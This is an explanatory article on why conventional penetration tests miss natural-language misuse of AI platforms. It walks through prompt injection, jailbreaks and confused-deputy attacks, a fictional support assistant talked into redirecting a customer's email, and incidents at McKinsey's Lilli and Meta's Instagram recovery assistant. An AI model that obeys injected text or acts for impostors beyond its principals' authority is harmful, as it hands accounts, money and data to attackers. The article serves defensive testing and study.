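# Testing AI platforms for misuse through natural language: what penetration tests miss and how threat models should change

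## What a penetration test does, and what an AI platform adds

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, to show which weaknesses an attacker could use and with what effect. The method was developed for networks, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs send requests to one another. In the past few years, many firms have begun to offer access to the same databases through AI platforms. An AI platform is a product in which a language model reads text, holds or fetches data and can act through connected software. A customer can ask it in ordinary English to find an order or pay a refund, but so can someone with no right to do either.

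Much of an AI platform is still conventional software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems, including chatbots, as one or more models built into many layers of such software. Those layers have logins, databases and servers, and the established tests apply to them unchanged. The model is an added component that processes text, and its output determines which of the ordinary functions run.

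### The stages of a conventional test

Two public documents describe how penetration tests are usually done. The older is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) present it as an overview of techniques, not a complete testing programme. The other is the *Web Security Testing Guide* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 4.2 is available, and version 5.0 is in development.

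NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and notes that other groupings are also acceptable. Practitioners often split discovery in two, which gives five stages: scoping, reconnaissance, discovery, exploitation and reporting.

Before testing begins, the client and the tester agree on goals, obtain management's approval and write the rules of engagement. This signed document states which systems the tester may attack and which are off limits, the hours of work, how any data the tester obtains will be handled, and the conditions under which everybody stops. In the *Web Application Penetration Testing Process* of GitLab, a software company, the tester also reviews architecture and data-flow diagrams at this stage. The tester may begin with almost no knowledge of the target (a black-box test), with the source code (white-box) or with something in between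 (grey-box). In grey-box tests of web applications, clients often supply accounts for several roles, such as administrator, approver and ordinary user, according to NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025).

During reconnaissance, the tester gathers host names, addresses, software versions, and a list of every page, form and parameter that accepts input. The tester can do part of this without interacting with the target. OWASP's *Testing*, an introduction to the foundation's method, also has the tester start by playing with the application to understand its logic.

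In the discovery stage, the tester compares the reconnaissance findings with databases of known flaws and with personal experience. Scanners automate much of this comparison, but they raise many false alarms and miss real faults. A person working by hand is slower but can find new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner misses.

Exploitation is the central step of the test. The tester tries to use each suspected weakness to confirm whether it is real, because a scanner shows only that a flaw may exist. Often an attack yields a little more access or information rather than full control, and the tester goes back to discovery with what the attack revealed. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would alone.

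Reporting takes place during the other stages, through logs and progress reports. The final report describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Repeating the original test afterwards shows whether the repair worked.

### What the tester checks

NIST's guide covers networks and systems in general and leaves the details of application testing to other publications. OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* (*WSTG*) provides those details. Its development edition has twelve chapters of tests, and the one on input validation has 22 numbered tests. Six areas cover what a reader needs to know about a web or API test.

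| Area | What the tester tries | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Default passwords, unlimited guessing, the password-reset form | Entry without valid credentials |
| Sessions | Stealing or reusing the token that identifies a logged-in browser | One person acts as another |
| Access control | Changing the order number in a request; calling an administrator's function from an ordinary account | Data or functions outside the account's rights |
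| Injection | Entering database or system commands in a form field | The server runs the text as a command |
| Configuration | Looking for old backups, exposed administration pages, open cloud storage | Access that nobody meant to grant |
| Business logic | Skipping a step, repeating a one-time action, altering a payment | An outcome that the firm's own rules forbid |

Some attacks on language models are named after injection. In NIST's example of injection, a web application puts a visitor's text into a database query written in SQL. If the application does not filter the text, any SQL commands in it run as part of the query. Programmers know how to prevent this, and a tester can show the fault with a single request.

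Business logic is harder to test. OWASP's *Testing for business logic* gives the example of a three-step login process in which a user skips from step one to step three. Each request may be well formed, but the order is wrong. A vulnerability scanner cannot detect such a flaw, so finding it depends on the tester's skill. NVISO adds that testers tend to overlook business-logic and access-control flaws because finding them takes manual effort, while the standard methods focus on technical faults such as SQL injection. Conventional testing was therefore already weak at catching misuse of functions that work as built, even before anyone connected a language model to them.

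The contents list of the development edition includes no test for prompt injection. OWASP treats the risks of language-model applications in a separate publication.

### A support assistant

Take an invented retailer with an invented support assistant. The assistant reads customers' messages in a chat window, email that arrives at the support address, and the retailer's help articles, which suppliers can edit. It has four tools, a tool being a function that the model can call:

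- look up an order
- refund up to $200
- change the contact email on an account
- search the help articles

It replies by chat and by email. All four tools run under one service account, the identity the assistant's software uses to access the retailer's other systems. Because the assistant serves every customer, this service account has wider rights than any single customer. It can read every order and change the contact email on every customer's account.

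Looking up an order and searching the articles only fetch information, but issuing a refund moves money, and changing the contact email sends a customer's messages to a different address.

### One request, step by step

A logged-in customer types that a lamp from her last order arrived broken. She gives the order number and asks for a refund.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context: all the text that the model reads before it answers. The context holds the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions, including its refund policy), descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the new message.
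2. The model processes the context and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. The model has no connection of its own to the orders database, so at this point the call is only a proposal.
3. The harness checks that the call has the right form and that its permission and approval rules allow it. It then sends the request to the orders system under the service account.
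4. The orders system recognises the service account and returns the record: one lamp, $45, delivered.
5. The harness adds the record to the context and runs the model again. This time the model proposes a refund of $45. The harness executes that call too, and the confirmation joins the context.
6. The model produces a reply with no tool call in it, and the harness sends the reply to the chat window.

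An agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls in this way. It may run the loop twice or fifty times before replying.

The harness does not pass on the customer's identity. The orders system receives a valid request from the service account, with nothing to identify the customer who prompted it. The harness therefore has to check that the order belongs to the woman in the chat, and a tester must establish whether it makes that check.

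The context mixes text from people with very different levels of authority. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) note in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that the operator's instructions, users' messages, retrieved documents and tool results often share a single natural-language context. If the assistant searches the help articles, a paragraph that a supplier wrote enters the same context as the retailer's refund policy, and current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

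### Prompt injection, jailbreak and confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a customer sends a chat message disguised as a new policy from head office, and the assistant pays a refund that the real policy forbids. It is indirect when the model reads the text in a document, email or web page. For example, a supplier hides an instruction in a help article, and the assistant changes the contact email of the next customer whose question brings up that article. Allahbakhsh and colleagues observe that in an indirect attack, the attacker may not be interacting with the model when it acts.

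A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, a user might ask for weapon-making instructions as part of a story and receive them.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, objected to this. In his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it requires joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking is an attack on the model's safety filters.

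Not everyone follows him. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, a vendor's article, reports that two widely used catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. That has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. But under this broader definition, a client who orders "prompt injection testing" could receive only a test of the model's refusals, and would do well to ask beforehand which of the two attacks the tester means.

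A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

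Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. No password leaked and no check failed. Hardy also noted that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

The support assistant is in the compiler's position because it acts for the customer with the rights of the service account. If a customer types a stranger's order number and the harness does not check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the assistant returns the stranger's name and address. The customer needs no injection or clever wording to do this. Hardy's remark about timing also applies. When a retailer adds a refund tool to an assistant that previously only searched help articles, it changes what every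 incoming message can do without changing the system prompt or the model.

### Saying and doing

Getting a model to say something forbidden is different from getting it to misuse its access. If the retailer's assistant produces abuse or instructions for a weapon, the harmful words appear in the transcript. If it refunds $180 to a person who bought nothing, the transcript may be courteous throughout, so a filter for offensive content could miss the fraud. The evidence would then be in the record of tool calls and the retailer's accounts.

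Disclosure falls between the two, but it belongs with misuse of access because the fix is to change what the assistant can reach, not what its developer trained it to refuse. A stranger's home address in a chat reply is only text, yet the assistant could not have produced it without access to the orders database.

Specialists have tended to divide the field along a similar line. Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary, has a long-standing form in network security and a newer one in AI. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers on conventional red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the conventional papers recorded an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, scanning, analyzing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. Commercial testers publish little of what they do, so practice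 may be less divided than the literature. Still, if the retailer hired a team that did only conventional red-teaming, it would examine the login page and the orders API but might never send the assistant a deceptive message. An AI red team might send thousands of such messages and never check what the service account is allowed to do.

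## Why plain-language instructions pass a conventional test

Suppose the retailer commissions a conventional penetration test of its website, its APIs and the servers behind the support assistant. A competent tester works through the usual checks and finds nothing serious. A week later, a stranger posing as a real customer emails the support address, says he has lost access to his old mailbox and asks the retailer to use a new address. The assistant changes the contact email on the customer's account, and her order updates and password-reset links start going to the stranger.

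His email is a false story followed by a request that honest customers make every day. It contains no code, no odd characters, and no command for the assistant to ignore its instructions.

### The support assistant, check by check

The email goes through the same loop as a genuine refund request, and the account system then changes the address. The table compares the tester's actions with the stranger's.

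| Check | What the tester tries, and the result | Why the email gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Guesses passwords and calls the account system without credentials; both fail | The stranger never logs in. The harness does, with the service account's valid credentials |
| Sessions | Reuses another customer's session token; the website rejects it | An email has no session to steal |
| Access control | Requests another customer's record from an ordinary account; the website refuses | The request comes from the service account, which may change any customer's contact email |
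| Injection | Puts database and system commands into the chat window and an email; the software handles them as plain text | The email holds ordinary sentences, and the tool call that follows is well formed |
| Configuration | Looks for exposed administration pages and old backups; finds none | The stranger uses the support address that the retailer publishes |
| Business logic | Tries to change a contact email on the website without re-entering the password; the website refuses | The assistant's tool reaches the same function without asking for a password |

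The tester could correctly report that the login was valid, the service account had permission, the request was well formed, and nobody broke into a server.

Two of the checks come close to finding the fault. A careful tester who reviewed the service account would see that it can change every customer's contact email and might recommend narrower rights, but this looks like a minor point if outsiders seem to have no way of using the account. In the business-logic check, the tester confirmed that nobody can skip the password step on the website. To find the fault, the tester also needed to ask which other routes lead to the same function.

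### Where the test falls short

Conventional tests miss this kind of attack partly because of how they define success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues observe that classical penetration testing is strongest when failure shows up as unauthorised access, exposed data or control over a resource. The changed contact email partly fits that definition, and any tester who saw it happen would report an account takeover. In their own example, which fits less well, an assistant that sorts a firm's security alerts retrieves text planted by an attacker and then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. The attacker has stolen no credentials, exploited no server and modified no database. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would still count this as penetration because the system failed at its purpose. They also acknowledge that conventional testers already weigh operational disruption and business consequences,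 so the gap is narrower than a simplified account of the method would suggest.

The access-control check also applies to the wrong party. It tests whether the account making a request has the right to make it, and the service account does. The stranger whose email caused the request has no such right, but the account system has no record of him. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

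Often the model is outside the test's scope. The rules of engagement may not cover a model that the retailer rents from another company. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) divides a security team's work into four concerns: static analysis, which reads source code without running it; dynamic analysis, which tests the application while it runs; penetration testing, which chains small flaws into a demonstrated attack; and AI red-teaming. It sorts a system's real weaknesses by the concern that can discover them. A test can find at most the weaknesses that belong to the concerns it covers. If 30% of the weaknesses could be found only through AI red-teaming, a test without it would find at most 70%. This calculation assumes that each weakness belongs to exactly one concern, which isn't always true, since an alert business-logic tester could also find the contact-email fault.

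Even when the model is in scope, trying an attack once reveals little. A tester can demonstrate an SQL injection with a single request because the database responds to the same input in the same way. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* lists this consistency among the assumptions that don't hold for language models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. A tester who tried it once with that request would have had an even chance of recording that the system resisted.

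A tester can make the model's output more repeatable by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero. NVISO recommends these settings for repeating old tests but warns that an attacker can still manipulate a model that uses them. Its article also describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the test suite lacked. NVISO does not name the team, so this is an anecdote, but it shows why testers cannot rely on a list of old attacks to cover the ones that users will invent.

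Finally, a test result goes out of date when the system changes. With conventional software, the firm usually knows when it has made a change. The assistant's behaviour, however, depends on the model, the system prompt and the help articles, and some of these can change without the retailer releasing any software. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such change. After finding a new class of attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, the company trained a new version of the model against them and supplied it to all Atlas users. The update was meant as an improvement, but any earlier test had been run on a model that was no longer in service. A supplier can also change the assistant's behaviour, to a lesser degree, by editing a help article without announcing it.

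### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

There is one more cause: nothing in the stranger's email marks it as hostile. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made this the centre of an argument in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, wrote that many security professionals with a background in web applications misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection. (The agency does not disclose most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

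The two look alike because in both, a system acts on text that it should treat as data. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it.

SQL injection and prompt injection differ in how they can be repaired. SQL has a formal grammar, and a database engine handles commands and stored values differently. With a parameterised query, the programmer gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the engine treats whatever the visitor types into the blank only as a value. If a visitor types a database command into the name field, the engine treats it as a name and does not run it.

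A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The retailer's refund policy and the stranger's email form one sequence of tokens, and both influence the prediction. Developers try to detect injections, train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark which parts of the context are data. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection.

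Course slides from UT Austin instead emphasize the similarity, grouping SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page that other people open) and prompt injection as an old class of bug on a new surface. David C also accepts that the attacks resemble each other, and objects only to the expectation that they have the same cure.

Experience with SQL injection gives testers the wrong cues. Someone looking for SQL injection tries quotation marks and command words, and a filter can at least look for the same things. For prompt injection, David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. Some firms put an "AI firewall" in front of the model to classify incoming text as malicious or harmless. OpenAI reports that these systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting a malicious message becomes as hard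 as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. An honest customer who had lost access to her mailbox might send the same words as the stranger, so the text alone would not distinguish them.

The problem extends to text that gives no instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools that help investigators examine digital evidence, points out that current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, plants an instruction of its own and flags any input that makes the model abandon it. If a document contains only a false statement, the detector has nothing to flag. However, false statements do not always work. The same paper cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments claimed that a piece of code had already passed an audit. The comments made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight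 code-review models.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully solve the problem for the support assistant, because its job is to do what customers ask in their emails. If it treated every email purely as data, it could summarise requests but not carry them out.

### Can the flaw ever be removed?

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair the particular fault in an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but a language model has no single fault to repair, because any text in its context may change what it does.

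The word "inherently" applies to the model, not the whole platform. If the harness blocked changes to a contact email until the customer had logged in, the address would stay the same even if the stranger's story completely deceived the model.

OpenAI reached a similar view of the model in the same month, writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk. A company that sells agents has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses, although it may gain from lowering customers' expectations.

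Since then, researchers have tried to turn this judgement into a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the way a model represents text. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "should" gets the same vector whether it comes from the retailer or from a stranger. They then work out how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the vectors alone. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

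½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible method is wrong once in a hundred times. Any overlap leaves some error, and from this and two further steps Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

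The overlap is obvious for the raw vectors, but the model adjusts each vector according to the surrounding text as it processes a sequence. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the adjusted vectors still overlap. The property they prove unattainable is also narrower than safety from prompt injection. It requires that decisions such as calling a tool depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its encoding, so that, for example, a string of meaningless characters could not turn a refusal into consent. A persuasive lie works through its meaning, so a model with this property could still give the stranger the account.

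*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) examines wrappers, layers that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. It proves that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass unchanged, and every output is safe. If a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt on the boundary of the unsafe region, a wrapper with the first two properties leaves each safe prompt unchanged and so must leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. That prompt is only just at the threshold of harm, so the proof shows that the wrapper can't be perfect, but not that any serious attack will succeed. It also doesn't cover systems that may reject or redirect a prompt.

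Neither proof covers a harness with fixed rules of its own. Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls, and models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also reject the claim that separation is impossible. They cite two methods that attempt it, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, and conclude that separation in current systems is fragile and hard to validate over many steps.

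Experimental results are similarly mixed. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that spotlighting, a technique for marking untrusted text, cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Its inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

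The NCSC's claim therefore holds up fairly well for today's models but poorly as a claim about every system that contains one. Nobody has shown how to make a model immune to hostile text, and the proofs give some reason to doubt that training or filtering alone will do it. But a retailer can protect a contact address without an immune model by using a rule that the model cannot override, and a tester can check such a rule by conventional means.

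### What conventional testers already know

Conventional testers have long looked for ways to misuse permitted actions. OWASP gives the example of a shopper who starts a purchase that earns loyalty points and cancels it once the points arrive. The tester checks whether the points stay on the account. Every request in that sequence is valid, as in the contact-email attack. OWASP tells testers to write misuse cases and learn the firm's rules from the client, and the test list in its *Web Application Security Testing* includes defences against application misuse. OWASP also recorded a debate about whether business-logic flaws were a new concept or variations on well-known principles, and the same debate has now started over AI.

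Social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, is closer still. Testers have long phoned help desks under false names to see what the staff would do. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to that worker and succeed, so it limits what any one worker can give away.

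The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. For a tester, one practical difference is scale. Help desk workers may grow suspicious and warn each other after a few strange calls, but the retailer has one model answering every customer, and an attacker can send it a thousand versions of the same story unless something outside the model detects them.

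Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They point out that conventional red teams took on the internet, cloud services and connected devices without becoming a different profession. These teams have also dealt with flaws that nobody can fully repair. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues also find that AI red teams often lack the realistic threat models, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools that conventional teams have.

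Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view. Its supporters hold that AI systems differ in kind from other software, and want separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They fear that forcing this work into the structure of cybersecurity would hold it back while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers follow the easiest path, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it.

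That reply is a good reason to put both kinds of expertise on one team, but it does not show that the old techniques are enough. Sinha and colleagues do not claim they are. They recommend randomised testing, ways of searching for rare failures, and reporting an unpatchable weakness as a class with many instances. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to organise the work.

A skilled conventional tester could have found the contact-email fault. The definition of success, the authority check and the scope are all set during planning, and a tester can correct them without knowing how a language model works. The data-flow diagram would show that email from strangers reaches a model that can change customer accounts. An experienced business-logic tester would ask who is allowed to make that change, and a social engineer could write a plausible message requesting it. If the harness doesn't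 check the sender, one successful attempt is enough to prove the fault.

Testing is harder when a retailer relies on the model's judgement to turn such messages away, because a single refusal proves very little. The tester needs many versions of the story, several runs of each and a way to estimate how often the assistant gives in, none of which a web test normally includes. Because the story has no fixed syntax, the tester cannot list every version that might work. And when the retailer's supplier replaces the model, the tester has to run the trials again, even if the retailer's own code hasn't changed.

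## Three incidents and the test that would have found each

The attack on the retailer's customer is fictional, but in the spring of 2026 thousands of Instagram users suffered a very similar one. Earlier that year, a security firm reported a serious flaw in an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey, and researchers showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's assistant leak a person's private meetings. News reports described all three incidents as AI failures, but the faults were in different places, and no single kind of test would have found them all.

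### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI platform that McKinsey launched in 2023 for its own staff. Consultants use it to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. Most public information about the incident comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, a blog post of 9 March 2026. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that the hack also promoted the company.

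On 28 February, CodeWall set an AI agent to attack McKinsey with no login and only a domain name to start from. By the company's account, the attack went like this:

1. The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. The documentation covered more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where the software accepts requests, and 22 of them required no login.
2. One of those 22 endpoints saved users' search queries to the database. Requests arrived as JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name. Lilli's software handled the values safely but copied the field names straight into an SQL command.
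3. The database's error messages repeated the field names word for word, which showed that outside text was reaching the command. Over fifteen more attempts, the error messages revealed the shape of the query, until live records came back.
4. The agent combined the injection with an access-control fault and read individual employees' search histories.

All this took two hours and, as CodeWall's founder Paul Price told The Stack, $20 worth of model usage.

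Lilli's programmers had used parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but only for the values. Parameters do not protect table and column names in the same way. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that OWASP's guidance warns of this gap. The usual fix is to accept field names only from a fixed list.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million fragments of the documents that Lilli searches. Two days later, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said that it had fixed the issue within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or client confidential information.

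Both accounts could be true. Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a security analyst's commentary, separates three things that CodeWall's post does not distinguish: the data an attacker could have reached, the data the agent opened, and the data that left McKinsey's systems. CodeWall emphasises the data within reach, while McKinsey's statement concerns what somebody opened. CodeWall published no screenshots or attack code, so outsiders cannot tell whether its totals are records the agent retrieved or row counts it inferred. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication, which would lend the figures some support if true. McKinsey's denial covers client data, but not the employee accounts and search histories that CodeWall says its agent reached. CyberMaterial's *McKinsey fixes AI system after hack* adds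 that McKinsey maintains the files stayed secure and only their names were visible, but McKinsey's own statement does not include this.

The AI-specific risk arose because McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, and the injection allowed writing as well as reading. With one database command, an attacker could have changed how Lilli answered every consultant in the firm, without releasing any new software. The altered prompt might skew financial advice or drop a rule against revealing certain data. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompt, but it asserts that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some firms log database changes and keep old versions of their settings.

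CodeWall lists "95 configs across 12 model types" under a heading that covers both prompts and model settings, and says separately that the prompts were in the writable database. Some of the 95 may therefore be settings, though commentators often describe them all as writable system prompts, as does Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026). The risk is much the same either way, since one altered prompt could affect thousands of people.

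A conventional penetration test could have found the way in. Such tests usually check for endpoints without a login, SQL injection and access to other people's records, and D'Angelo and Kiledjian class the incident as an ordinary application-security failure. Yet Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests missed the flaw for more than two years. He sells a competing service, and McKinsey's statement does not mention earlier tests, but his claim is plausible. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used scanner, which found nothing, and Kiledjian explains that most tools and methods try different values but don't change the field names.

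A thorough conventional test is therefore the right one for this fault. A person or a capable agent has to examine each open endpoint, including the field names. This would be easier with the source code, because the reviewer could read the line that builds the SQL command. An AI red team that only sent messages through Lilli's chat window would probably have missed the flaw, however inventive the messages were.

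Knowledge of AI matters when the tester judges how serious the flaw is. Reporting only a leak of chat logs would have understated it. The tester also needs to ask what else in the database influences the model, such as its instructions, its document index or the rules on who may see what. Wharton similarly recommends asking after any breach whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether its earlier answers need checking.

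Whether CodeWall had permission to run the attack is disputed. Price regards McKinsey's public disclosure policy as explicit authorisation. Kiledjian replies that such a policy is not blanket permission to go through a production database, and that nobody has confirmed Lilli was in scope. A firm that commissions a test can avoid this dispute with signed rules of engagement.

Wharton pairs Lilli with an even simpler case. In early 2026, a researcher found three Sears Home Services databases that had no password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents. Any competent configuration check would have found the unprotected databases.

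### Instagram account recovery

Meta's AI support assistant helps people who cannot get into their Facebook or Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending the assistant to all accounts on both services, with the power to reset passwords.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

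The attacker, who appeared to be in the account owner's area, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to use an email address he controlled. He then received the means to reset the password at that address. He needed no access of his own, because the assistant could start a reset for any Instagram account.

Many press accounts said that people had talked a chatbot into breaking the rules. Krebs on Security (2026) described instructions for tricking the bot and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who compared the attack to social engineering. He said AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first.

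Meta gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. The system sent the reset link when it should have rejected the request.

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives both versions side by side: hackers tricked the chatbot, and a code path failed. They agree on the main events, since somebody asked and the link went to the wrong address. They differ over which part of the system should have stopped it. Some details don't match either. Several outlets say that the assistant attached a new email address to the account, while Meta mentions only a reset link sent to an address that did not belong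 there.

Meta's explanation fits the evidence better. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes one demonstration in which the hacker asks for the change and the assistant makes it without question. The hacker doesn't use repeated arguments or hide an instruction in a document. The repair Meta promised before relaunching the tool is also conventional. The recovery system will compare the email address with the account's records before any reset begins.

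Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is true only if "the tool" means the chat component alone. For someone who lost an account, the assistant was part of a recovery service that lacked the check and gave the account to someone else.

The sources also disagree about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. MacRumors reported that the attack appeared to bypass it in some cases. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers said their method failed against every account that used it. Meta also says that an attacker could log in only to accounts without it. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that accounts with two-factor authentication had been targeted with password resets but not taken over. The sources probably disagree because an attacker could trigger a reset without the second proof, which looks like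 a bypass, but still needed it to log in.

Meta's total in the Maine filing is 20,225 people. The letter to Nebraska, which reports 37 people there, explains how Meta counted them. Meta included users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the result an upper bound because some of the resets may have been by the real owners recovering their accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total. The count is an upper limit on takeovers, but the number of attempts could be higher because it leaves out anyone whose password an attacker reset without managing to log in.

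Press reports listed the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force among the best-known victims. The Next Web reports that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attackers had used this method. It also reports that more users lost access the day after Meta declared the problem fixed, and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. Some of the later reports may come from owners who had only just noticed a takeover, but there is not enough published evidence to tell.

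A business-logic test through the chat would have found the fault. The tester asks the assistant to send a reset link for a test account to an email address that has never belonged to that account. If the link arrives, the fault is proven. Testing the ordinary password-reset form might have missed it, because the failed check was in a separate code path. The retailer's website and assistant differed in the same way.

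If the client allows it, the tester should also send the same request directly to the recovery system, without the model. If the system accepts a mismatched address, the check is missing from the ordinary software, and neither rewording the request nor retraining the model will fix that. If the system rejects the address but the chat still delivers the link, the tester has to look at how the assistant reaches the account system. This comparison would settle most of the disagreement between Meta and the press.

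An AI red team could also have found the fault if its instructions had covered the assistant's actions as well as its written output.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can answer questions about a user's Google Calendar by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can therefore give the model text to read.

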